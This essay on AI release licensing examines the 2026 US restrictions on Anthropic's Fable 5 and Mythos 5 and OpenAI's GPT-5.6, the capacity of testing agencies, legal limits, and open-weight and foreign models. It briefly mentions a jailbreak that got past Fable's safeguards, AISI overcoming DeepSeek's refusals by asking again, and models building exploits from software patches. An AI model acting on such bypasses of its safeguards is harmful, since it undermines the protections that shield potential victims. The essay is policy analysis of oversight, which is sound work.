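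The comparison between reactors and AI models fails because models are replaced quickly and can be copied. A four-year review is a small part of a reactor's decades of operation, but a four-year review of Heron would outlast several generations of models. A reactor also stays in one place, so inspectors can return to it. An open-weight model can be copied onto a thousand computers, which could make a mistaken approval harder to correct.

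### No sound figure yet for a delayed AI release

There are few estimates of what the public loses when an AI release is delayed, and none from 2025 or 2026 seems sound enough to use in the calculation. A September 2026 forum post, *how much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, describes the same problem for pauses in development. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. Those figures cover compliance and leave out the benefits that customers lose while they wait.

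In July, the newsletter Divergent Compute suggested in *OPEC for Tokens?* that government control over releases was propping up prices. It reports that the price of a given level of AI ability had been falling about fiftyfold a year, but fell only about 6 percent in the first part of 2026. It names release controls as one of several possible causes and does not estimate their effect. The controls also began only in June, so the timing is weak evidence that they caused the slowdown.

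A developer's lost sales would be a poor substitute for the missing figure, because customers can keep using an older model or buy from a rival. The public loses only the value the new model would have added over those alternatives. If 10 million people would each pay $5 a month more for Heron than for what they have now, a month's delay costs them $50 million, whatever happens to the developer's revenue. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) predicts that delays would hurt American companies but does not assume that Chinese companies would gain all the lost revenue.

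The value of avoiding a catastrophe is no easier to establish. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduces a method by the economist Chad Jones, who now works at Anthropic. The method starts from what people pay for small reductions in the risk of death, such as the several hundred dollars that airbags add to the price of a car, and implies that society should spend much more on AI safety. But this supports licensing only if licensing reduces the risk more than spending the same money on research or better defenses would.

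### What researchers could measure

Developers will not soon learn from experience how likely a catastrophe is. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 0.2 percent per model, they would have to release about 1,500 models without a catastrophe (3 divided by 0.002). At 24 models a year, that would take more than 60 years, and the later models would be very different from the early ones.

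The harm from delay is easier to study, because some countries have already waited longer than others for new models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, including how often the companies delayed or withheld models in the EU and UK and whether regulation was the reason. Researchers could compare similar firms in the United States and Europe during those delays. A short review would seem to do little harm if European programmers finished as much work with older models, but critics would have the evidence they now lack if those programmers fell behind and stayed behind.

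An agency could also track what happens after it refuses to license a model. If a rival released a similar model six months later, officials could check whether any harm followed and how many attackers had already found a substitute. They could record how quickly defenders with early access repaired their systems, and use court and insurance records to measure how often victims identified the responsible developer and recovered their losses. Together with the blind tests of detection described earlier, this evidence would replace most of the invented figures, but not those for the chance and size of a catastrophe.

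Better procedures could make that remaining disagreement matter less. If each review cost only $10 million in delay and wrongly stopped 1 percent of safe models, it would break even at a 0.04 percent chance of danger instead of 0.2 percent. People whose estimates of that chance differed by a factor of five could then support the same review.

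## Whether a government agency could run the process fairly and in time

A quick and accurate review needs an agency with clear rules, enough staff and some protection from political pressure. The United States began controlling the release of frontier models in June 2026 without first creating such an agency. Officials have since restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A future licensing agency could learn something from those cases, although much about them remains secret.

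### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June and gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. Officials also had to design the voluntary framework for early access. Under the text published by the White House, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency, decides which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

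The government helps select the "other trusted partners" who receive a model after its review of up to 30 days. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may be the only customers. If Heron's developer gave officials access on 1 April, the partners could have the model on 1 May, but a hospital outside the group could not tell from the order when it could buy the model.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thought the NSA had classified its model wrongly could not sue for breach of the order. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model.

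The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and doesn't make clear who has the resources to develop the tests. It also warns that dangerous models could escape review if developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the danger.

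### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had put Fable 5 on sale only days before the government ordered it to restrict access. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available only to selected organizations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The directive required it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

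On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. No statute required approval of Fable 5, but CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" it.

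These events are well documented, but accounts of the reasons for the order come mostly from interviews and social media posts. The government has not officially published Lutnick's letter. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts reports that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it.

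The administration says it asked first and acted only when Anthropic refused. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei declined to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes another official who said the company's response had damaged trust. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports those concerns as another possible reason, but could not establish who had gained access to Mythos or how.

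Anthropic disputes how serious the jailbreak was. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and it found that other companies' public models could discover them without a jailbreak. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source at the company who said officials called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. But an administration official told Axios that the two sides had already talked for hours that morning.

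A technical agency could have settled part of this dispute quickly by trying the same technique on Fable 5 and rival models and comparing the flaws each one found. Withdrawing Fable would have protected almost nobody if the rivals did as well, but the government would have had a strong case for acting if Fable did much better. Neither side has published such a comparison by an independent tester.

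Requiring a license before release might not have prevented the jailbreak. Someone found it even though, according to Anthropic, the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. An agency would therefore need a procedure for responding within days to new evidence about a model it had already approved.

The secrecy also makes it hard to rule out revenge. In March, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on the military's use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The Center for American Progress, which strongly criticizes the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A published explanation could have protected the government from this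 suspicion and helped Anthropic answer the charge.

### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would receive its new models at first, and that the company had told the government who they were. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. But it accepted the restriction as the quickest way to a general release.

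Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, described a stronger form of control, in which the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. Altman complained publicly about "the government picking the customers". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

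OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no public document shows that anyone threatened the company. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat to every other developer. That inference is reasonable, since OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused, but it is unproven, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep the government as a customer and ally.

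OpenAI's tests had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the company's "Critical" level for hacking. The government may have used a lower threshold or had other evidence, but outsiders cannot tell which. Heron's developer would therefore learn little from the episode about whether its own model would face the same restriction.

### What a fair process needs

According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, the administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would start using it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Conner noted that in mid-October it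 was also unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Officials have good reasons to keep some details of their tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model on them, and a detailed description of a dangerous skill could help criminals. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that test methods may stay classified. She points out that export rules have for decades publicly set the encryption key lengths and computer speeds above which a company needed a license. Companies could work out their obligations while the government's methods stayed secret. Officials could similarly announce that they will review any model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software without help, but keep secret which software they use in the test.

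| Requirement | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | What critics propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | None | A public list of the abilities that trigger a review |
| Deadline | None | None; the restriction lasted about two weeks | 30 days for a normal review, 72 hours for an emergency one |
| Reasons | A letter that Anthropic says lacked specifics | None published | A written decision, with only the secret parts removed |
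| Appeal | No published procedure | No published procedure | Another government authority, then a court |
| Protection from favoritism | None visible | No published criteria for choosing customers | Fixed terms for the agency's leaders and protected funding |

The first of these requirements is harder to meet than it looks. Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation requires a minimum set of experiments. The government's action in June would not qualify, because no known experiment determined the result. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also illustrate their point that an AI product is hard to define. Both used the same underlying model, but the jailbreak concerned safeguards that Mythos 5 partly lacked by design. Officials could judge the model, its safeguards, the list of customers or all three together, and each choice would need different tests.

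The lack of reliable probabilities for AI's harms, which Carpenter and Ezell discuss as Knightian uncertainty, also limits how an agency can meet its duty to give reasons. It can't honestly write that Heron has a 0.3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but it can report that Heron broke into 6 of 20 defended networks when the published limit was 2, and that the proposed safeguards failed in 4 of those 6 cases. A court can review a decision based on those findings, and the developer knows what it has to fix.

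Lawmakers who set a deadline must choose who bears the risk if the agency is slow. De Mooy would let a developer release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes another legal power and states its grounds. Rasser would also let emergency orders lapse if officials miss their deadlines. These rules protect developers from endless delay, but, as with OpenAI's similar proposal, an overworked agency would let dangerous models through. Such deadlines work better if the law also gives the agency enough testers.

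An agency that can only approve or refuse will often do too much or too little. De Mooy suggests a short list of permitted outcomes, from release with conditions to a delay while officials collect specific evidence. Rasser would respond to a narrow jailbreak by requiring a repair and extra monitoring. That approach might have let hundreds of millions of people keep their access to Fable 5 in June while Anthropic fixed the problem.

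Favoritism can enter at several points. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the other party's. A company could also report a weakness in a competitor's product. Amazon's role in June was complicated because it develops its own AI models but has also invested billions in Anthropic and provides much of Anthropic's computing. Rasser argues that letting one company's unverified claim determine what the public may use is itself a form of industry capture. An agency could reduce the problem by reproducing every reported weakness before it acts. In urgent cases, it could act first, but only for a few days at most.

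These requirements also conflict with one another. Publishing detailed reasons helps a company to appeal but can reveal a dangerous technique. Short deadlines limit political pressure but leave less time for testing. Legislators have to settle these conflicts in the statute, or officials will settle them separately for each company. In a 2023 Stanford study, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and argued that many regulatory goals cannot all be met at once. They also questioned whether the government has the technical and institutional capacity that such proposals assume.

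### Staff and money against the pace of releases

CAISI, the government's civilian testing body, is the obvious starting point for a licensing agency, but it has had a difficult year. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has run it since. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI.

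CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy cites reports that the administration told it to stop days after Trump signed the June order. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to two White House advisers. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the decisions. Some people AP interviewed thought the move could bring CAISI more influence and money, while others feared that political advisers could soften or suppress its findings.

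GovAI counted 375 releases by four leading companies over eight years, or about 47 a year. If CAISI spent its whole budget examining all of them, it would have roughly $213,000 for each. Third Way's higher estimate of its budget, $15 million, would raise this to $319,000. The 299 full-length attempts at a simulated attack in the earlier example would cost about $300,000 for computing alone. UK AISI, with eight times CAISI's budget, would have about $1.7 million per release. Most releases are minor models that no agency would need to examine closely, so either agency could spend more on each major one, but neither could test every model thoroughly.

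UK AISI reported in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models since late 2023, or about 15 a year. Its staff built many of the tests themselves. It has no power to refuse a release, so a developer loses nothing if testing runs late. If it became a licensing authority with the same staff, it would have to finish on time.

Both bodies depend on companies' cooperation. CAISI's parent institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not require public reporting and left out some frontier developers. A licensing law would solve the access problem immediately, but the government would still need people to do the testing.

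An agency also can't plan only for the average workload. Suppose 24 models a year arrive at random, and reviews vary in length but occupy one team for about 30 days on average. In theory, two teams have just enough time for the work. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review can begin.

| Teams | Share of time busy | Chance that a model has to wait | Average wait |
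|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 98% | Nearly three years |
| 3 | 66% | 43% | 13 days |
| 4 | 49% | 17% | 2 to 3 days |

With two teams, the queue would take many years to grow that long, but it would keep growing, because the teams would almost never have a quiet month to catch up. An agency that meets its deadlines will therefore have testers who seem idle about half the time, and a legislator looking for savings might cut them. The testers could spend the quiet periods writing new tests, which also takes a long time. CAISI announced a partnership with Scale AI in February 2025, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported on the partnership's first test, a set of 600 chemistry questions, in late October 2026.

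Congress could strengthen CAISI without creating a license. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Rasser agrees with critics that CAISI is too exposed to politics at present. He would make it the technical core of a new agency, but only with legal independence and protected funding.

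### Letting the manufacturer certify its own product

An agency short of staff can delegate some of its work. The Federal Aviation Administration has long authorized employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to inspect every part. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which this arrangement failed.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the airplane's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail's horizontal surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some of the FAA officials evaluating the airplane did not know about the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both airplanes crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators in China and Europe grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA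 did. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

The FAA has certified many safe airplanes through delegation, but this case shows that a late change can make an earlier approval worthless. Suppose Heron's developer tests a version that breaks into 5 percent of simulated networks, then trains it further until it breaks into 20 percent. If the company's own examiners decide that the change is too small to report, the agency will license the final version without having reviewed it. The law should set out which changes require a new report, and agency staff should repeat the most important tests on the final version.

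Delegated examiners also need protection from their employers. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over who does this work at a manufacturer and prohibited managers from interfering with them. The White House accord on AI has fewer safeguards, and no court can enforce it. The companies choose their own auditors, and AP points out that they can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. CNA reported that at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Those dates will make it easier to notice a broken promise, but a government agency would still have no independent way to verify that the controls work.

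### What American law allows

Even an agency with good staff and fair procedures could lose in court over its legal authority. The president cannot create a licensing requirement without authority from Congress, and under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the administration had imposed under emergency powers, and according to Rasser, this doctrine was central to the decision. Control over the release of frontier models would probably raise the same issue.

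In June the government used export-control law to get around the problem, in an order to Anthropic. Dasgupta (2026), in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*, says the order was based on the Export Administration Regulations. Under their "deemed export" rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department can also notify a single company that it needs a license for a particular product, and Mondaq (2026) says the department has done this increasingly often, including with Nvidia's chips. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

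The law probably does not stretch that far. According to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites, when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, and the user receives an answer, not the technology behind it. The government can reply that an answer may itself contain controlled technical information, such as working code for an attack, but that would justify controlling only certain answers, not the whole service. Transformer argues that officials also wanted to stop Americans from using Fable 5, and chose export law because Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model.

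Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorized the order. It also relies on the Berman Amendment, which exempts informational materials from the president's emergency economic powers. That argument would mainly stop the government from turning to those powers if its export-control case failed. The 2018 export-control act exempts decisions under it from the usual federal law on agency procedure and judicial review, so a challenger has to prove that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge may decide that there is nothing left to rule on. The government could then restrict a model for a few weeks at a time without a court ever ruling on whether it has the authority to do so.

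A statute from Congress would solve most of these problems, but not necessarily the First Amendment one. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, which requires people to get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films. It held that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court, where the censor bears the burden of proof and a judge must rule promptly.

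The closest precedent for AI is a case about encryption. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export license to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before judges settled the question. The ruling is therefore not binding, but the panel's criticisms would apply equally to the secret framework.

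Heron's developer would have a weaker claim than Bernstein. Bernstein published code that other mathematicians could read as an expression of his ideas, whereas nobody can read Heron's 400 billion parameters that way, and the company sells a service that can act on other people's computers. A license based on whether Heron can break into a network would probably survive a court challenge more easily than one based on the opinions it expresses. If a court did treat the release as speech, the burden of proof would be the most vulnerable part of a licensing law, because *Freedman* puts it on the government and a license normally puts it on the developer. Congress could reduce the risk of losing in court by writing short deadlines and quick judicial review into the law, which fairness to developers requires anyway.

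### How an agency could prove that it is ready

Congress could make the agency show that it can run the process fairly and on time before giving it a veto. For a year or more, developers would have to submit their models and the agency would issue decisions with no legal force. Carpenter and Ezell similarly recommend learning from other forms of regulation before copying the drug approval system.

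Punctuality is the easiest quality to measure. An agency with a 90 percent chance of meeting each deadline would have less than a 5 percent chance of meeting 29 in a row (0.9^29), so a run of 29 would be good evidence that the agency does better than 90 percent. At 24 models a year, that run would take about 15 months. The agency should count a review as complete only if it has run every planned test, because otherwise it could meet its deadlines by cutting tests short.

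The agency could test whether its criteria are clear by asking developers to predict from the published text whether each new model is covered. If they are wrong about one model in three, the text is too vague to use for licensing. Two teams should also judge the same 20 models separately. If they disagree on six of them, a developer's result depends too much on which team it gets.

Researchers could test for favoritism by giving reviewers identical evidence about a fictional model and varying only the description of its developer. Some reviewers would read that the company had publicly attacked the president, and others that it had praised him. With 200 reviewers in each group, if 30 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other refused the license, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The test would not detect pressure from above, so the agency should also publish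 a log of every contact with the White House about a pending decision, leaving out only details that would reveal a secret technique.

The last test would repeat the events of 12 June. On a Friday afternoon, an outside company would give the agency a jailbreak for a model with millions of users, without saying that it was an exercise. Within 72 hours, the staff would have to reproduce the jailbreak, try it on rival models, ask the developer to respond and explain in writing what restriction, if any, the danger justified. Some of the planted jailbreaks would be harmless, and an agency that recommended leaving the model on sale in those cases would earn more trust than one that recommended a shutdown every time.

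## Open-weight models, foreign developers and rules across borders

Even an American agency that reviewed models fairly and on time would have no authority over a laboratory in Beijing. If the board refuses Heron a license in May and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model in November, the refusal keeps the ability from criminals for six months at most.

### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

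Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how falling training costs affect rich and poor developers. Chips deliver more computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less computing for the same result:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, and Pilz and colleagues name two effects of this improvement. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first.

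They cite estimates that computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computing power needed to classify images to a fixed accuracy halved every nine months. If the same rates held for Heron, the cost of matching it would fall about 3.6-fold a year (2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9)). If Heron cost $100 million to train, a company with $10 million could match it after about 22 months. By then, $100 million would buy the equivalent of ten Heron training runs, and Heron's developer could be selling a much better model.

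Pilz and colleagues conclude that supervising the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. This supports a national license only if the nation can regulate those developers. The leaders' advantage also shrinks as an ability nears its maximum. For example, once a cheap model can break into almost any hospital's computer systems, a better model gives an attacker little more.

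The 22 months apply to someone who has to train a model alone. Anyone can download a published model the same day.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. The gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight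 models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier on a separate index of hacking ability.

The true gap could be smaller or larger than these estimates. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so they may be closer than they look. But *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public benchmarks with private ones, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost half, which would turn Epoch's four months into almost eight. AISI also warns that its result does not predict when an open model will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

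The gaps are measured between release dates, so a license can change them by delaying a release. Suppose a review delays Heron from May to August. If the Chinese model still arrives in November, defenders who had to wait for Heron's general release get three months with it instead of six. If the Chinese company needs Heron's answers to train its own model, that model might slip to February, and defenders would keep their six months. A license therefore delays models trained on a licensed model's answers more than it delays models developed independently.

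### What a few months can buy

Mozilla received early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to better models and to Mozilla's improved techniques for directing them, so access alone would probably have achieved less.

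A security patch protects nobody until people install it, and in the meantime it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3, an open model, had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using patches that were public but had not yet reached users. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may have to wait months for a scanner's manufacturer to approve an update.

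Security firms could also use the time to study the attacks Heron produces and train their monitoring software to recognize them. This advantage can outlast the gap, because firms can move on to the next closed model while criminals use the open one.

A lead of a few months would help much less against a biological weapon. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorization, which was exceptionally fast, and their developers knew which virus they were fighting. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could use a shorter lead to tighten screening of DNA orders, but they also warn that biology may favor attackers so heavily that even a superior model cannot provide a defense. AISI measured only hacking, so the lead in biology may not be four to seven months.

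### What happens to a license when a model is published

Publishing a model's parameters permanently ends its developer's control over who uses it and how. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI notes that people with the parameters can often undo this training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI simply asked again a few times. A regulator that licenses an open-weight model is therefore approving every later user and altered version.

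One response is a stricter test before publication. Officials would remove Heron's safeguards and train it further on hacking, as an attacker might. They would also require more evidence of safety than for a model the developer can withdraw. Testers can sometimes do part of this work even when the developer is foreign. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July.

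In the simulated attack "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished in one of ten attempts. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in an average of 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot then published the model's parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Neither agency could have prevented publication, and a model so far behind the leaders might have passed a reasonable test anyway.

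Legislators could instead exempt open-weight models. This would spare universities and small companies from licensing and avoid a constitutional dispute. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. But with an exemption, a developer refused permission to sell Heron could publish its weights, which is more dangerous than selling it. The White House's voluntary framework leaves out open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

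Officials could also leave publication unrestricted and control the computers that run the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A user would need about 15 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece, and most people would have to rent them from a company that could verify their identity. Heron, with 400 billion parameters, would fit on three. This control weakens as smaller models improve. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

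The Trump administration prefers bans on particular Chinese models to a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Such a ban could keep a model off American cloud services, but a criminal abroad could still run a copy. Applying a stricter test to models clearly more capable than those people can already download, and exempting the rest, would focus officials' effort on cases where refusing publication could still make a difference.

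### The case for openness

A company can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to its own work and know that nobody will change or withdraw its copy. AISI also uses published parameters for some of its safety research. Open-weight models can be cheaper to use as well. AISI calculates that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help defenders who have to check thousands of programs, but attackers can get the same prices.

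Hugging Face investigated its July breach with help from GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face had the staff to use an open model in an emergency and many hospitals don't.

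Z.ai tried a compromise in August by delaying publication of GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled conditions (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting ones, and argues that the release lent credibility to both sides of the debate. If defenders need three months on average to prepare, and their times vary as in Commey's model of withheld releases, only about 14 percent would be ready after two weeks.

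### What China requires

China already requires something close to a license for public AI services. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content such as incitement to overthrow the state.

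The company tests its own model and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the national office also reviews the application. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of which involve politics, discrimination, unfair business practices or personal rights. At least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list of forbidden ones. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions on a list it should answer, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

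Because officials can withhold acceptance, the filing works as a license for public services. Unlike most American proposals, it has numerical pass marks, but these apply mainly to what the model tells people. Heron could answer every political question acceptably and still hack into a hospital's computers. The measures do not cover a company that develops a model without serving the mainland public, and it is less clear whether they cover one that only publishes parameters. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argues that the government has the power to limit open releases, and that its failure to do so suggests it had not considered the security risks serious enough to act.

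On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register such exports immediately, before the new list takes effect. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) reports that the draft's thresholds include 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. If Heron were Chinese, it would fall below the compute and parameter thresholds, but its ranking might bring it under the rules.

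The Commerce Ministry says it wants to keep criminals and other non-state attackers from using AI against critical infrastructure. It also promises automatic licenses for open-source development, so that exports can proceed as soon as a company registers them, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state newspaper Global Times. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites, finds it unclear what this would mean in practice. Open models will keep appearing if registration is a formality, but if officials start refusing registrations, the effect abroad could be large, because Chinese laboratories supply nearly all up-to-date open models. China could then do more than an American licensing agency to keep Heron's open equivalent away from American criminals.

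### What the European Union can do

Developers can release general-purpose models in the EU without a licence or prior approval. But under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Heron's developer knows its planned compute before training begins, so it would have to give notice long before release. Unless it persuaded the Commission that Heron, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, it would also have to test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

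Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can block a model only in the European market, but this power covers American and Chinese developers that supply models there. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk. The Commission could order a company to withdraw an open model, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

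| System | What triggers it | Can officials stop a release? | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing rules | A public service that can influence opinion | Yes, before launch in mainland China | Unclear if the developer only publishes parameters |
| China's draft export rules | Transfer of certain advanced AI technologies abroad | Yes, by refusing an export license | Automatic license on registration |
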